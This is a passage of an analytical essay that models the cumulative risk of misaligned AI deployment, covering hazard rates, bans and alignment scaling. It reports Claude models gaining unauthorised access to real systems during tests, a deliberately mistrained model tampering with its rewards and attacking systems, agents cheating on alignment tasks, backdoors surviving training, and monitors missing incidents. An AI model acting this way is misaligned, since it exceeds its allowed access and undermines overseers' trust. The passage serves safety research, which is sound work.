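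In Aschenbrenner's draft, if risk grows quickly enough with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns, the hazard rate keeps rising even when nearly everybody works on safety. Using a low estimate of the returns to research, he finds that an ε of 0.75 with a β below 0.5 would be enough for this to happen. He calls this case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside because nothing anybody did would prevent catastrophe.

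*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites health's growing share of spending and the sharp rise in alternative energy research as evidence that a shift towards safety happens. Both do fit the theory. But health care mainly protects the person who pays for it, whereas an AI company's spending on safety mostly protects other people, so its customers' growing wealth gives it a weaker reason to spend more.

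### Is the danger temporary?

The growth models give a reason to believe in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", a period in which a civilisation is able to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to avoid it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a well-known version of the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord thinks that asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars pose little danger, and that the perilous period began with the first atomic bomb. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, the risk over a thousand years would be 84%, but it would stay close to 17% if the danger passed after this century.

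In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model of Ord's to show how much depends on the danger passing. The model gives every century the same value and the same risk r, so the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. That is four centuries at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the survivors of a dangerous century face equally dangerous ones afterwards. People who think existential risk is very high therefore can't also claim that reducing it has astronomical value, unless the high risk is temporary.

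Thorstad's formula for a time of perils has a risk r for N centuries and a lower constant risk after that. If the risk is 20% for three centuries, the chance of surviving them is 51%. If it then drops to 0.1%, the expected future is about 513 centuries, compared with four if it stayed at 20%. But because the later risk is constant, the total hazard H still grows without limit and catastrophe is still certain eventually. Half of the civilisations that survived the perils would be gone after about another 69,000 years. A time of perils makes H finite only if the risk afterwards keeps falling, as in the growth models, or reaches zero.

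A risk of 0.1% per century would worry few people, and natural hazards keep the risk above zero anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the natural risk below one in 870,000 a year and leave it out of their model. For AI, the practical question is whether the hazard falls a long way within decades. Ord and Thorstad disagree about whether to expect such a fall. On the Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad says that the time of perils hypothesis, on which today's high risk is a temporary peak, is unlikely to be true. This doesn't commit him to expecting disaster, because someone can reject both the temporary peak and the high estimate of today's risk. The compounding argument applies in full to anyone who accepts that estimate and expects no decline.

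A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis. He objects, however, that Aschenbrenner's draft makes consumption the source of the danger. The risks that worry people most seem to come from new technology, and richer people don't reduce those by buying less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that writers have mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it, and they believe their revised model answers the criticism. In that model, technology raises the hazard directly, and society gives up consumption by banning risky methods of production or paying for protection.

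The revision still has a single planner who weighs the benefits and dangers for everybody. In a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant cites the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the approach treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also identifies a lack of coordination as something that could keep the hazard from falling, and it adds a danger specific to AI. If powerful systems acquire fixed values before people realise that growth is making the world riskier, those systems may underestimate the risk, and the measures that would have reduced it may never be taken.

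These objections weaken the growth models most in the situation that the deployment argument describes. Ten developers who each keep the profit from a release but share the danger with everyone else don't act as a single planner, and their customers' growing wealth may increase that profit as much as it increases concern for safety. A government could act as the planner for companies within its borders, but the hazard would still include the risk from companies elsewhere.

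## Is the hazard falling as developers learn?

Even without a planner, developers could make the hazard fall by getting better at their work. In the example of ten developers, the 1% chance per decision is the chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned multiplied by the chance that its developer deploys it anyway. These could be 20% and 5%, for example. Better alignment methods would lower the first. Better tests would lower the second, and so might a warning shot, an AI accident short of catastrophe that makes developers or governments more careful. If both chances halved, the chance per decision would drop to 0.25%.

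### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin", the 2022 essay that set out Yudkowsky's time limit. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that developers must align a dangerously powerful system on the first serious attempt. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already build small models that show particular alignment failures and work towards standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings.

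Christiano expects capability to rise gradually enough for this learning to matter. He argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so training should weed out systems that hide their abilities. Before any system can design molecular machines, others will have done something slightly less impressive. Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear in advance, partly because a capable system may deliberately look aligned. Christiano answers that researchers can study this deception early and, if they solve it, go on to observe the other problems, which hardly matter if they don't.

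He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Once AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment work greatly. People would still have to judge the AI's proposals, but Christiano thinks that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every field. This would make each advance safer only if alignment research sped up more than capability research. If both went twice as fast, developers would reach each level of capability sooner, but with the same safety knowledge as before.

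Christiano is less hopeful about institutions than about science. Engineers usually have to solve a problem before their product will work. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger before AI poses a meaningful existential risk every year, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity would respond well. So researchers might learn a great deal about alignment while companies remain just as willing to deploy misaligned systems.

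### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how useful AI is for alignment research, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their automated researchers, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known alignment failures in other models. These included deception, power seeking, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

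For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. Another agent read the code beforehand and rejected methods that trained on the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

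The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect closes half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero for that failure.

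The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated by being the best of about 150 attempts.

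In another experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. If each generation of models could do this for its successor, alignment might not fall far behind capability.

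The study covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure, so it tests Christiano's claim about checking answers where checking is easiest. Nobody has a benchmark for new or very rare failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. In the main experiments, a Claude model served as both examiner and judge in the audits, and it might miss the same problems the agents miss. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

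The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the study's reported results came from cheating. A researcher more determined to win might cheat more successfully. Chen and colleagues also worry that harder failures will appear only when a model works for days at a time. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

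### Why learning may not be enough

Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will make AI safer and conclude that this help probably won't be enough over thousands of years. Their argument is about reliably detecting dangerous systems, but much of it also applies to deployment decisions.

They first argue that most safety techniques depend at some point on something fallible, which they call bottlenecking. A human supervisor can miss a warning, a shutdown switch can break, and programmers can make mistakes in the code that monitors a system. This is true, but several fallible safeguards can together be very reliable. If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail only once in a million. But if a common cause defeats all three one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Correlation between safeguards therefore makes disaster more likely,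 whereas correlation between developers' decisions usually lowers the chance of at least one bad deployment. Bottlenecking is a good reason to expect some risk to remain, but not to expect it to be large.

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "perfection barrier" for the near-perfect safety that survival over a long period requires. With a constant hazard, a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years requires an annual risk below about 1 in 28,000. For 50 years, the limit is about 1 in 475, so the barrier is high mainly because they chose a long period. Developers also don't need to reach it at once, because the total risk stays limited if the hazard falls fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the risk tends to grow, since AI systems keep getting more powerful and old safety techniques may not work on new systems. Whether they are right depends on how well safety methods carry over from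 one generation to the next. The study of automated researchers tested this only for modest increases in size and capability.

Their proviso that the risks are "not perfectly correlated" is too weak on its own, because some independent risk also has to persist. It also leaves out the dependence that learning creates. If a survivable failure in one system leads developers to repair all of them, that failure lowers the later risks. Cappelen and colleagues describe many "somewhat independent events", with different systems in different places under different forms of oversight. That is a reasonable picture of the distant future, but a handful of companies now train most of the leading models by similar methods.

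One objection to relying on AI-assisted safety is equilibrium fluctuation, the idea that even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, it won't always. On this view, each new capability may open a period in which existing safeguards don't fully control it, and enough of these periods will eventually produce a disaster.

Suppose each period carries a 2% chance of destruction. After 35 periods the total risk would be about 50%, and it would keep rising towards certainty. But if each period were 10% less dangerous than the one before, the total would never exceed about 18%. If each were only 2% less dangerous, it could reach 63%. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect dangerous periods to recur. They give weaker reasons to think that these periods won't become less dangerous, and the near-certainty of disaster depends on that.

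They also doubt that developers would stop at a safe point even if they reached one. A company with a powerful, perfectly controlled system could probably gain much more power by giving up a little control, and in the long run the temptation might be overwhelming. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model seemed to be the best-aligned it had released, but was also much more capable than any earlier one and used more autonomously. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a later model, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rating of its alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's assessment of the risk had risen even as its models seemed to become better aligned.

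### Accidents as lessons

Accidents might make developers more careful, or persuade governments to ban the most dangerous research. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small accidents are likely but probably won't change much, while an accident that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban but is much less likely. For an accident to lead to a ban, people must also see clearly that an AI system caused it, and adjusting a few of the system's features must not be enough to prevent a repeat. Even large harms don't always lead to bans. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and cars kill over a million.

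Safety work may also prevent the accidents that would have taught people the most. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to make the most of any accidents that do happen, and holding the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

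Small accidents in the summer of 2026 tested how companies respond. On 30 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, as the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) noted.

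Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also added software that blocks suspicious actions in real time and alerts a person, because it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and extended its monitoring of how staff use its agents. It asked outside testers to check that their test environments are sealed and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

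These incidents meet only some of Cappelen and colleagues' conditions for a warning shot that leads to a ban. AI systems clearly caused them, but the damage was limited and engineers could see how to prevent a repeat. The companies made repairs, which should lower the hazard from failures of the same kind. It is less clear that the repairs will help with other kinds.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had already found that flawed training exercises, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, contribute heavily to misaligned behaviour. By the spring of 2026 it was producing new exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the exercises it was using and reinstated them only after fixing them. This resembles equilibrium fluctuation, in which safety fell behind production and then caught up. Human review was also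 a bottleneck, since reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To test whether the repairs mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises. In simulations, that model was willing to attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own rewards to succeed at tasks. The same model before this training, and several of the company's released models, behaved much better in the simulations used for comparison. This is better evidence of learning than a list of new precautions, because it compares results with and without the flawed exercises.

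### Do newer models behave better?

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents, including a fourth it had found in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a configuration error left the model connected to the internet. Seven runs went wrong, but four of them involved the same model attacking the same target. The seven runs are therefore much closer to one failure with several consequences than to seven independent accidents.

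Anthropic then recreated the most serious case as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took comparable actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic partly attributes the incidents to a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with the task. That tendency has also generally become less common across its released models, though Mythos 5 was an outlier that did unusually badly on these tests.

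These results may not carry over to the real world. In every harmful run of the simulation, the two newer models first stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic's checks before release had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in later tests, but another new set, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident.

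Anthropic's risk rating rose during the summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Three weeks later, a company-wide report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

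The models did not necessarily become more dangerous in those three weeks. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that one of the incidents had happened in April and gone undetected for roughly three months. Another dated from January, so part of the evidence for a higher rating already existed when Anthropic published the July one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, mentions a similar case, in which the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse.

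Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of that model, he writes that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is slowly rising. He considers the absence of a major disaster only modest evidence against this.

### What can incidents reveal about a hazard rate?

The number of incidents that companies report depends on how many happen and what share of them people notice. If the true number halved while the share noticed tripled, the reported number would rise by half. Anthropic, for example, began reviewing its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed its own failure. The first review, of about 141,000 records, missed one of four incidents. A later search of about 481 million records found all four and nothing else as serious.

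That is reassuring about how rare such incidents have been at Anthropic so far, but four is too few to reveal a trend. If one half-year produced four incidents and the next produced two, the drop could easily be chance. With an unchanged true rate, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

Incidents also measure the hazard only indirectly, because the deployment argument concerns systems that are both misaligned and capable of serious harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned task, and it had run them without the cyber safeguards that its released models have. Fewer incidents of this kind might mean that developers are getting better at alignment in general, or only at securing their tests.

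Nobody can estimate the rate of catastrophe directly, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. If the hazard were 0.2 a year, the probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 45%, compared with 67% if it were 0.1. Four such years would therefore favour the lower rate by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. They can't rule out much, either, because even a hazard of 0.75 a year would leave a 5% chance of no catastrophe in that time. These calculations also assume a constant hazard, but the systems of four years ago were far less capable than today's.

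Giving successive models the same test avoids some of these problems because the test doesn't get better at finding failures, so the drop from about 80% to about 30% is more informative than a count of incidents. But a test becomes less informative once developers know it well. Anthropic has added the behaviour behind its incidents to its pre-release tests, so a good result on them in future could reflect preparation for those particular cases. The total danger also depends on how often people put models in situations like these. If later models behaved badly in 30% of such situations instead of 80%, but faced them 2.7 times as often, the number of harmful actions would stay about the same.

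## Would solving alignment end the hazard?

Better-behaved models lower the hazard but don't remove it. The only exception to the deployment argument is an event that removes the hazard for good, such as lasting governance or a solution to alignment that every developer uses. If such an event is possible, the chance of a misaligned deployment is the chance that one happens before that event.

### A race between two events

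Suppose that the hazard of a misaligned deployment is 5% a year and that an ending event arrives at a rate of 10% a year. In any short period, a deployment is half as likely as an ending event. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the deployment is therefore 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. If d is the yearly rate of deployment and s the yearly rate of ending events, the chance that a misaligned deployment has happened by year t is

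d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)t))

The probability that misaligned AI has been deployed is 18% after five years and 26% after ten, and it levels off at 33%. If no event could end the hazard, the probability would reach 78% after thirty years and keep rising towards 100%.

The table gives the eventual chance for several rates of ending events. The last column uses the 20% yearly hazard of the ten developers from the earlier example.

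| Ending events per year | Average wait for one | Misaligned deployment comes first, at 5% a year | The same, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forever | 100% | 100% |
| 0.26% | 380 years | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 years | 83% | 95% |
| 5% | 20 years | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10 years | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 5 years | 20% | 50% |

For deployment to be 95% likely, its rate has to be 19 times the rate of events that would end the hazard. Someone who puts the deployment rate at 5% a year and still calls deployment nearly certain must therefore think that such an event would take centuries to happen.

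The final odds depend only on the ratio of the hazard to the speed of alignment research. If AI doubled both, the outcome would come sooner, but there would still be a one-in-three chance that a dangerous system was deployed before alignment was solved. Restraint lowers the risk because it reduces the hazard without slowing alignment research. If nobody deployed a dangerous system for ten years while alignment research continued at the same rate, there would be a 63% chance of a solution in that time, and the eventual risk would fall from 33% to 12%.

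The constant rate also assumes a solution exists. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible. If there is a 20% chance that he is right, and nothing else would end the hazard in that case, the eventual risk would be 47%.

### What counts as a solution?

Suppose a solution arrives at the same 10% rate but removes only nine-tenths of the hazard, leaving 0.5% a year. The chance of a misaligned deployment within a century is then 58% instead of 33%, and it keeps rising after that. To end the hazard, a method has to work on later and stronger systems, be cheap enough to use, and reach every developer that could build a dangerous system.

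Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure whether a method keeps working as models grow. He defines the alignment burden as the effort a method needs to keep one kind of risk, such as deception, at a fixed level of safety. For a model of capability N, measured for instance by its size, he writes the burden as

B(N) = a × N^α

and compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget. If α is above 1, the share grows until the developer can't afford it. When a model becomes 100 times larger, an α of 0.6 makes the burden about 16 times larger, so its share of the budget falls by five-sixths. An α of 1.15 makes the burden 200 times larger, and its share doubles.

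Canale's own measurements are fairly encouraging. Using public data on small text classifiers, he found that the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with an α of 0.60. For open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was about 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions and about zero for correcting false answers, though both burdens grew faster towards the top of the range. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, α was 0.89, too close to 1 for him to draw a conclusion. He makes no claim about the most advanced models. Each α applies to a particular method, so a better method could lower it.

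His mathematics gives a reason not to extrapolate from small models, because the total burden adds up risks that grow at different rates, and the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. In a toy model with invented numbers, measurements at the sizes a developer can observe suggest an α of 0.91, while the fastest-growing risk that the developer corrects has an α of 1.15. A method could therefore look practical for years and then become impractical.

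Developers also need to know that a method works. Canale planted a backdoor in his test models, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. When he knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove it. When the safety training didn't target the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, developers will probably not be able to be confident that they have solved the problem, and will have to either gamble on deployment or block it. If they gamble, part of the hazard continues even if the method happens to be sound, because nobody can tell whether it is.

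### The alignment tax

Writers on AI use the term "alignment tax" for the resources needed to make a system safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development, and argues that American and Chinese developers are rationally choosing to keep it as low as they can. Its main example is that major laboratories have shut down safety teams. This is weak evidence about the total amount of safety work, since a company can move the work elsewhere.

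The tax has sometimes been small or even negative. Canale reviews studies of training on human feedback, a standard way to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. OpenAI found that this training made its InstructGPT models worse at some language tasks, but a change to the method recovered most of the loss. In another study, the training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples. Companies will readily adopt a safety method that also improves their product, but it is harder to get them to adopt one that protects other people and does nothing for the customer.

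*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that produce goods with workers and AI services. The owners let an AI agent decide how to use the AI capacity, and the agent diverts some of it to an unauthorised task. Competitive prices partly restrain the diversion, but when it also harms other firms, investors in AI may not bear all the losses. Likewise, an AI developer that weighs only its own losses will spend less on alignment than the danger justifies.

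Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes a scenario in which a lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Stronger systems arrive no later than they otherwise would. The lost service is a modest sacrifice for everyone else, but a lab that did this alone would give up revenue that its rivals kept.

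Labs may also use part of any safety improvement to move faster. In Gan's model of three racing labs, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. But they speed up, because each extra month of delay now adds less safety. They raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

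### When only some developers use it

In the earlier example, ten developers each decide twice a year whether to deploy a system, with a 1% chance each time of deploying a misaligned one. If eight of them adopt a perfect solution, the number of risky decisions over ten years falls from 200 to 40, and the chance of at least one misaligned deployment falls from 87% to 33%. With partial adoption, the risk still accumulates, but five times more slowly, so the chance reaches 87% after fifty years instead of ten.

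The developers who decline the solution will probably be riskier than average. Suppose eight careful developers each had a 0.5% chance per decision and two careless ones had 3%, which keeps the average at 1%. If only the eight careful developers adopt the solution, they remove two-fifths of the total hazard, and the ten-year chance falls from 87% to 70%. If only the two careless ones adopted it, the chance would fall to 55%. An alignment tax makes the first outcome more likely, because the developers least willing to make sacrifices for safety are usually the ones already taking the most risk.

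A solution that works everywhere is therefore worth much more than one that works very well in a few places. Publishing it would help, since no developer could then claim not to know about it, and so would building it into the tools every developer already uses. But neither would stop a developer from using a cheaper method to get the same capability.

### Could the first aligned AI protect everyone else?

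If an aligned AI could stop misaligned ones, universal adoption of alignment methods might not be necessary. In *Marginal risk is BS*, David Krueger criticises developers who excuse a dangerous project by saying that others are already running similar risks. He reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each would contribute a third to a tenth of the total danger, which is still far too much. A commenter replied with an example in which one developer's share is much smaller.

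There are three developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Any such system has a 10% chance of being aligned well enough not to. Whichever is built first settles the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent the later misaligned ones and a misaligned one would destroy humanity. The chance of doom with n developers is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that the first one is misaligned:

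0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Somebody builds one | Doom, if the first settles it | At least one misaligned system, if nobody prevents later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 97.8% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 90% | almost 100% |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, and the total can never exceed 90%, however many developers there are. The last column uses the same chances without a protector, so every additional system is another opportunity for failure, and the total approaches certainty. The first-mover assumption reduces many separate risks to one, so solving alignment in advance would be extremely valuable. If 90% of such systems were aligned instead of 10%, the chance of doom could never exceed 10%, even if some developers ignored the solution.

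Krueger agreed that his figures were naive, because a second misaligned system adds little harm once a first has done the damage, but replied that they are more accurate when the risk is small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building a superintelligence instead of 80%, removing one of three developers would cut the total risk by a third, compared with 3% in the commenter's example. He also noted that the example ignores how additional developers intensify competition. If the third developer's arrival made everyone hurry and halved the chance of alignment to 5%, the chance of doom would rise to 94%, mostly because of the haste.

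The 90% ceiling also assumes that the protection is perfect and permanent. If the aligned system had a 1% chance each year of missing a dangerous rival, half of the worlds it protected would be lost within 69 years. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a more modest route, in which developers first create AI agents as trustworthy as the most reliable and competent people, then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems. This could produce methods for aligning stronger systems, but somebody would still have to get every developer to use them.

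### A solved problem in many hands

In August 2024, alignment researcher Seth Herd published an online forum post titled *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He expects people to use a solution to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, follow its owners' orders. He thinks that obedient AGI is easier to build than AGI with good values of its own, and that the people who run AI projects like having power.

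Herd doubts that the first such system would prevent others. If capability rises fairly slowly, the system couldn't melt the world's graphics chips. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone, which could fail or lead to nuclear war, and its owners might not dare to try. More groups would then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. Any group could order its AGI to hide, make itself more intelligent, build its own factories, and attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, since whoever attacks first probably wins.

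The AGI in this scenario isn't misaligned, because it does exactly what its owner intends. So Herd doesn't show that misaligned deployment would remain a hazard after alignment was solved. He describes a different danger that accumulates in the same way, but across owners instead of developers. If each owner had a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, nine owners would have an even chance of going 77 years without one. With a hundred owners, the chance of avoiding an attack would fall to even after only seven years.

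After two days of discussion, Herd added that humanity might survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems. He pointed out that the nuclear standoff has held so far with only nine participants. He also came to expect that the first owners would see the danger and try to stop the spread, even if doing so was risky. He hoped they would agree on a moratorium, use their AGIs to enforce it, and share the benefits widely.

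One commenter on the post doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. This disagreement matters more than any other to Herd's conclusion, because if defenders can usually recover from a surprise attack, owning an AGI gives nobody a reason to strike first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance as an open question. It warns that work on AI defences can also speed up attacks, and mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Herd quotes a narrower condition from Eli Tyre, that preventing the spread becomes necessary only if the decisive form of conflict favours attackers or the more intelligent side, and someone can also prepare for it cheaply or quietly.

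*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that aligning each system is absolutely necessary but probably not sufficient, because people can misuse aligned systems and AIs can compete with one another.

### Can powerful AIs keep each other in check?

Both the commenter's example and Herd's scenario end with one winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether to expect one superintelligence or many, and the outcome could be quite different with many. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues overlooked a way to survive. Many superhuman AIs might exist, most of them misaligned and some beyond human control, yet none could take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to why no human has caused an existential catastrophe.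 No individual is capable of it, and large groups that might want it find it hard to coordinate.

In Dung's scenario, developers have already deployed misaligned AI, probably many times. He therefore challenges the step from deployment to catastrophe, but not the argument that developers will deploy misaligned AI.

In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept such worlds as a fifth survival story and support it with a simple model. Suppose, for illustration, that each superintelligence has a 50% chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity is equally likely to get everything or be destroyed. With many, about half would be aligned, and if the AIs bargained instead of fighting, the aligned ones would secure about half of the world's resources for people. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed half to a 50% chance of losing everything.

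This model assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. With ten systems, the chance that none is aligned would then be about one in a thousand. But if every developer used the same method and it failed without anyone noticing, all ten would be misaligned, and ten would be no safer than one. Although correlation between developers made at least one bad deployment less likely in the earlier analysis, here it removes the aligned systems that would have protected people.

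Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections to their own model. The AIs might fight, misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and an alignment tax might leave the aligned AIs weaker. The tax could be decisive over the thousands of years they consider. If both sides started with equal resources, and the aligned AIs' resources grew by 4% a year and the misaligned ones' by 5%, the aligned side would hold 28% of the total after one century and 5% after three centuries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that states that don't give priority to gaining power tend to lose influence to states that do, which may threaten catastrophe even if the AI itself is aligned.

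A balance among AIs also wouldn't necessarily protect people. Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence works between states because their powers are roughly comparable, and humanity may have no way to deter AIs far stronger than itself. Carlsmith likewise argues that many misaligned systems could compete and cooperate with each other while leaving humans permanently without power. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), however, even a misaligned AI too strong to punish limits what it takes from people, because impoverished people produce less for it to take later. This protects people only while the AI wants something they produce.

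Adding a fifth way to survive lowers Cappelen and colleagues' estimate of doom, but not always by much. If each of the original four has a 10% chance of working, doom is about 66% likely, and a fifth with the same chance reduces that to 59%. Dung concludes that their method gives an upper bound, since it leaves out any survival story nobody has thought of. Arguments that list the steps to disaster, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound because they leave out other routes to disaster. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, where an unlisted reason would be surprising. But people can list those reasons because they have seen friends miss parties many times, and nobody has yet seen a world with superhuman AIs.

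## How long would governance have to last?

Governance could also end the hazard if it never lapsed. But real bans can lapse when governments change, rivals cheat, or a generation that never saw the danger doesn't see the point of the rule. The hazard would then return, even if the ban had stopped deployment entirely until that point.

### A ban that lapses and returns

Suppose that a worldwide ban is in force today, and that nobody deploys a misaligned system while it holds. The ban lapses at a rate of 3% a year. During a lapse, the hazard of a misaligned deployment is 5% a year, and governments restore the ban at a rate of 10% a year. Let B be the chance that the ban is in force and L the chance that it has lapsed, in both cases with no misaligned deployment so far. They change at the rates

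dB/dt = −0.03B + 0.10L

dL/dt = 0.03B − 0.15L

The 0.15 covers the two ways a lapse can end, in a restored ban (0.10) or in a deployment (0.05). For a world that starts under the ban, the chance that nobody has deployed a misaligned system by year t is

B + L = 1.054 × e^(−0.0088t) − 0.054 × e^(−0.171t)

The chance of a deployment is therefore 4% after ten years, 32% after 50 and 56% after 100. Without a ban, it would be 39%, 92% and 99%. The second term in the formula almost vanishes within a few decades, leaving a steady hazard of about 0.9% a year. That is less than a fifth of the original 5%, but because it is constant, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit. The chance of a deployment passes 99% after about 530 years, compared with 92 years without a ban.

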